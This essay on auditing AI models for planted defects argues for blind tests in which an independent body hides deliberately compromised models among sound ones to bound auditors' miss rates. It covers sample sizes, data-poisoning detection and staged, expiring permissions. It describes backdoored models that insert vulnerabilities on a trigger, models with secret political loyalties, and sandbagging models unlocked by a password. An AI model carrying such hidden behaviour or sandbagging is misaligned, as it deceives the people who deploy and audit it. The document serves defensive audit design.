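The designers of a drug trial choose its error rates before it starts. AI auditors can't do this, but an independent body could measure their error rates by giving them models that it had secretly compromised. The results would put an upper limit on how often auditors miss the kinds of defect it planted.

### Hiding compromised models among sound ones

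A positive control is a sample with a known defect, used to check that a test works. For AI audits, an independent body would send the auditor a mix of compromised and sound models without saying how many were compromised. The auditor would have to record a verdict on each model before learning which ones were compromised.

An auditor that catches all 29 compromised models in a test has shown with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 10%. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9 to the power 29, or 4.7%. A test of 28 would be slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.2%. An auditor that misses one model needs a test with 46 compromised models to support the same claim, and one that misses two needs 61. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41, so its result does not support the claim.

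NASA uses the same number for inspectors who look for cracks in critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft. They must show a 90% chance of detection with 95% confidence (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*). One approved method requires at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of a chosen size, plus specimens without flaws, because an inspector could otherwise pass by calling every part cracked. The result applies only to that inspector, method and flaw size.

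How low the limit has to be depends on the stakes. The table uses the earlier base rate of 2% and false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Miss rate shown to be below | Compromised models to catch without a miss | Highest loss ratio at which a clean result justifies acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 93 |
| 20% | 14 | 233 |
| 10% | 29 | 465 |
| 5% | 59 | 931 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,655 |

These loss ratios are cautious because they treat the upper limit as the actual miss rate. An official who initially thought every miss rate was equally likely would expect a miss rate of about 3% after 29 straight catches.

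The body should fix the number of models in advance, because otherwise an auditor could keep testing until it got a lucky run. Requiring a perfect score is also harsh. An auditor with a miss rate of only 2% would have a 56% chance of passing a test that required it to catch all 29 models, but a 77% chance of passing a test of 46 models that allowed one miss.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) shows why the test needs sound models too. It describes a model that inserted vulnerabilities when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. A blind auditor examined samples of the model's output and reported a hidden behaviour in all ten runs, but it also reported one in nine of ten runs on a sound model. A "yes" therefore multiplied the odds of a backdoor by only 1.1. Asking the auditor to name the trigger worked much better. It named the right one in nine runs on the compromised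 model and in none on the sound one. The body should therefore count a catch only if the auditor identifies the defect. (Ten runs on one pair of models are still a long way from a test on 29 different ones.)

Britain's AI Security Institute used other rules worth copying in its sandbagging game. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to have a password that restored its performance, which proved that the defect was real. To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and no sound model more than 50%. They also had to back their accusations with clear evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues add that test models must not reveal their defects when asked directly, because that would make them trivial to catch.

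Planted defects can also reveal that an audit is broken. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own software for auditing safety benchmarks. The software rewrote test questions to see whether models' scores changed. On two benchmarks, one kind of rewrite never reached the scoring program, so it could not have changed any score. No one could have detected this from the reported numbers, and a later repair introduced another bug. A backdoor scanner with a similar fault might pass every model as clean, but testing it on deliberately compromised models would expose the fault immediately.

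A perfect score on 29 models is still weak evidence about defects that the body did not plant. If 15 of the models had fixed-phrase backdoors and 14 had secret loyalties, the test would show only that the miss rate was below 18% for the backdoors and 19% for the loyalties. The body would need 29 models of each kind to show that both rates were below 10%.

### Methods that fail for different reasons

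Repeating one method soon stops adding evidence, so auditors need a second method that misses different models. They can check this by running both on the same compromised models. Suppose a scan of the weights and a search of the training data each miss 30 models out of 100. If those misses are unrelated, only about nine will get past both. If both miss the same 30, the second method adds only false alarms. Auditors should therefore report how many models got past every method, as well as each method's own miss rate.

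Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four approaches. Infrastructure security keeps attackers away from the weights and training data. Data auditing searches for poisoned examples and records where the data came from, and model auditing examines the model's behaviour and weights. The fourth, AI control, monitors and restricts the model while it works, in case it has been compromised despite the other three. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped.

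Infrastructure security is little help against a dishonest supplier, who controls the infrastructure. But one part of it, checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, is useful with any supplier. If the model in use has the same fingerprint as the audited model, the buyer knows that the audit applies to it, though the match doesn't show that the model is clean.

### Access to the training data

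Access to training data can reveal defects that conversations with the model do not. Lamerton and Roger found nothing with prewritten questions unless the auditor knew which politician their models secretly favoured. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three. These counts are small, but even one poisoned example would give an auditor something to investigate.

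Poisoned documents could be far rarer in a real attack. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with poisoned documents averaging 1,150 tokens. If every document were that long, the 250 poisoned ones from Anthropic's experiment would be among 87 billion. An auditor who read a million documents at random would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing at least one. An automated filter could check them all, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would flag 87 million harmless documents.

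A good filter makes the attack harder. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, though that would still be only 0.0003% of the data. They also cite Phantom Transfer, an attack that got past defenders who knew exactly what it was targeting. As a positive control for data audits, they suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still work.

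Data access helps most when an outsider has poisoned an honest developer's model, because a dishonest developer could give the auditor a cleaned copy of the data.

### Reporting what the result supports

Kaur's 22-entry reporting template covers tests in which a model produced no harmful answers. The table adapts the template's most important entries to a hypothetical backdoor audit.

| Field | What it records | Example |
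|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | What counts as one independent test | One complete audit of one model |
| Sample size | How many independent tests the auditor ran | One audit of the model on offer, plus 29 of compromised models and 59 of sound ones |
| Detection rate on a positive control | How often the method catches a known defect | 29 of 29, so the miss rate is below 10% |
| False-alarm rate | How often it flags an acceptable model | 0 of 59, so the rate is below 5% |
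| Claim licensed | The strongest claim the numbers support | A clean result cuts the odds of a fixed-phrase backdoor at least ninefold |

The last entry would stop a supplier from advertising this result as evidence against secret loyalties.

Kaur uses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model to show why it matters what counts as one trial. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would get a harmful answer. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact figures for both the number of harmful cases and the number of tests.

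### Permission that expires and widens in stages

A buyer with partial evidence can start by giving the model a narrow role. In the earlier example, the buyer could use a model for drafting public text immediately and for internal code after a clean result from the weak audit. Roles with loss ratios between about 78 and 465 would need an auditor who had passed the 29-model test. Critical infrastructure, with a ratio of 1,000, would need a better audit than that.

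Months of trouble-free drafting should count for little when the buyer considers a wider role, because a backdoor could have stayed inactive throughout.

Permission should also end on a fixed date unless the buyer renews it, which would require a new audit. The drug Makena stayed on sale during years of argument because the FDA had to act to remove it. With an expiry date, a similar delay would end the permission. A company that needs six months to replace a model, as DoorDash does, should get the new audit's result at least six months before the permission expires.

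Each update to a model also needs a new audit. The auditor does not have to repeat the 29-model test every time, because that test measures the auditor. But the auditor would need to repeat it after changing methods or starting to audit a very different kind of model.

The buyer and supplier should agree in advance which results would trigger or lift a restriction. Suppose a flag from the weak audit suspends a model from writing internal code, where the loss ratio is 30. The odds that the model is compromised are then about 1 to 6. A clean result from a second, unrelated audit of the same quality would lower the odds only to about 1 to 10, so the suspension should continue. If the second audit had a miss rate of 10%, a clean result would lower the odds to about 1 to 58, and the buyer could lift the suspension. The agreement should therefore set a maximum miss rate for the second audit.

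### Certification and seeded tests in 2026

The US intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme has shown that blind testing is possible on a large scale. Reese and colleagues report that its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and the standards agency NIST ran them on its own computers against models the teams had never seen. The detectors had no network access, so they couldn't send information about the hidden models back to the teams.

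Many of the models were small and did a single job, such as classifying images, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. But one round in October 2024 used 136 language models for testing. If half had backdoors, that would be enough to test two kinds of backdoor with 29 models each. The programme's final report, published in January 2026, recommends that a dedicated red team (a group that plays the attacker) or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems.

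A certification body could issue the mark that Fedasiuk proposes for model weights. He wrote in April 2026 that NIST was fast-tracking a standard protocol for testing model integrity, but he did not say whether it would measure auditors' miss rates. If it doesn't, buyers who see a mark based on it would know that the model had passed a test, but not how often auditors using that test miss problems.

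Banerjee and Aarne want the government to run exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models, using copies of the developers' training systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become mandatory for large federal contractors. The poisoned models would make good positive controls for audits because the people who built them would have been trying to win.

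Banerjee and Aarne also propose voluntary NIST security standards at three levels, for attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and about $1 billion. A certificate for model weights could similarly include the budget of the team that planted the test backdoors. A low miss rate against a $1 million team would be weak evidence about what an intelligence service could hide.

### Secrecy, refusal and false confidence

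Publishing the tests would show attackers what to avoid. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their exercises and keep the details of data filters confidential. A certification body could publish its error rates and the broad kinds of defects it planted, but keep the compromised models secret until it retired them. Outsiders could not check its work before then. A Chinese supplier that failed a secret American test would have some reason to suspect protectionism, and allied governments might agree.

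Suppliers may also refuse to let auditors inspect their weights or training data. A refusal is weak evidence that a model is compromised, because honest developers have trade secrets too. If 90% of suppliers of compromised models would refuse and 80% of suppliers of sound ones would, a refusal multiplies the odds of compromise by about 1.1. But it prevents the auditor from using better methods, so the buyer should keep the model in roles where an audit that misses many problems is tolerable.

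The prospect of wider use would give some suppliers a reason to cooperate. It would be a weaker incentive for the Chinese developers of open-weight models, because they earn nothing from users such as Airbnb.

Finally, a certificate could make buyers careless. If a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor ninefold, but the buyer then gives the model access to systems where it could do nine times as much damage, the expected loss is about the same as before. A certificate should therefore state its scope and the upper limit on the audit's miss rate, so buyers can judge which roles it justifies giving the model.
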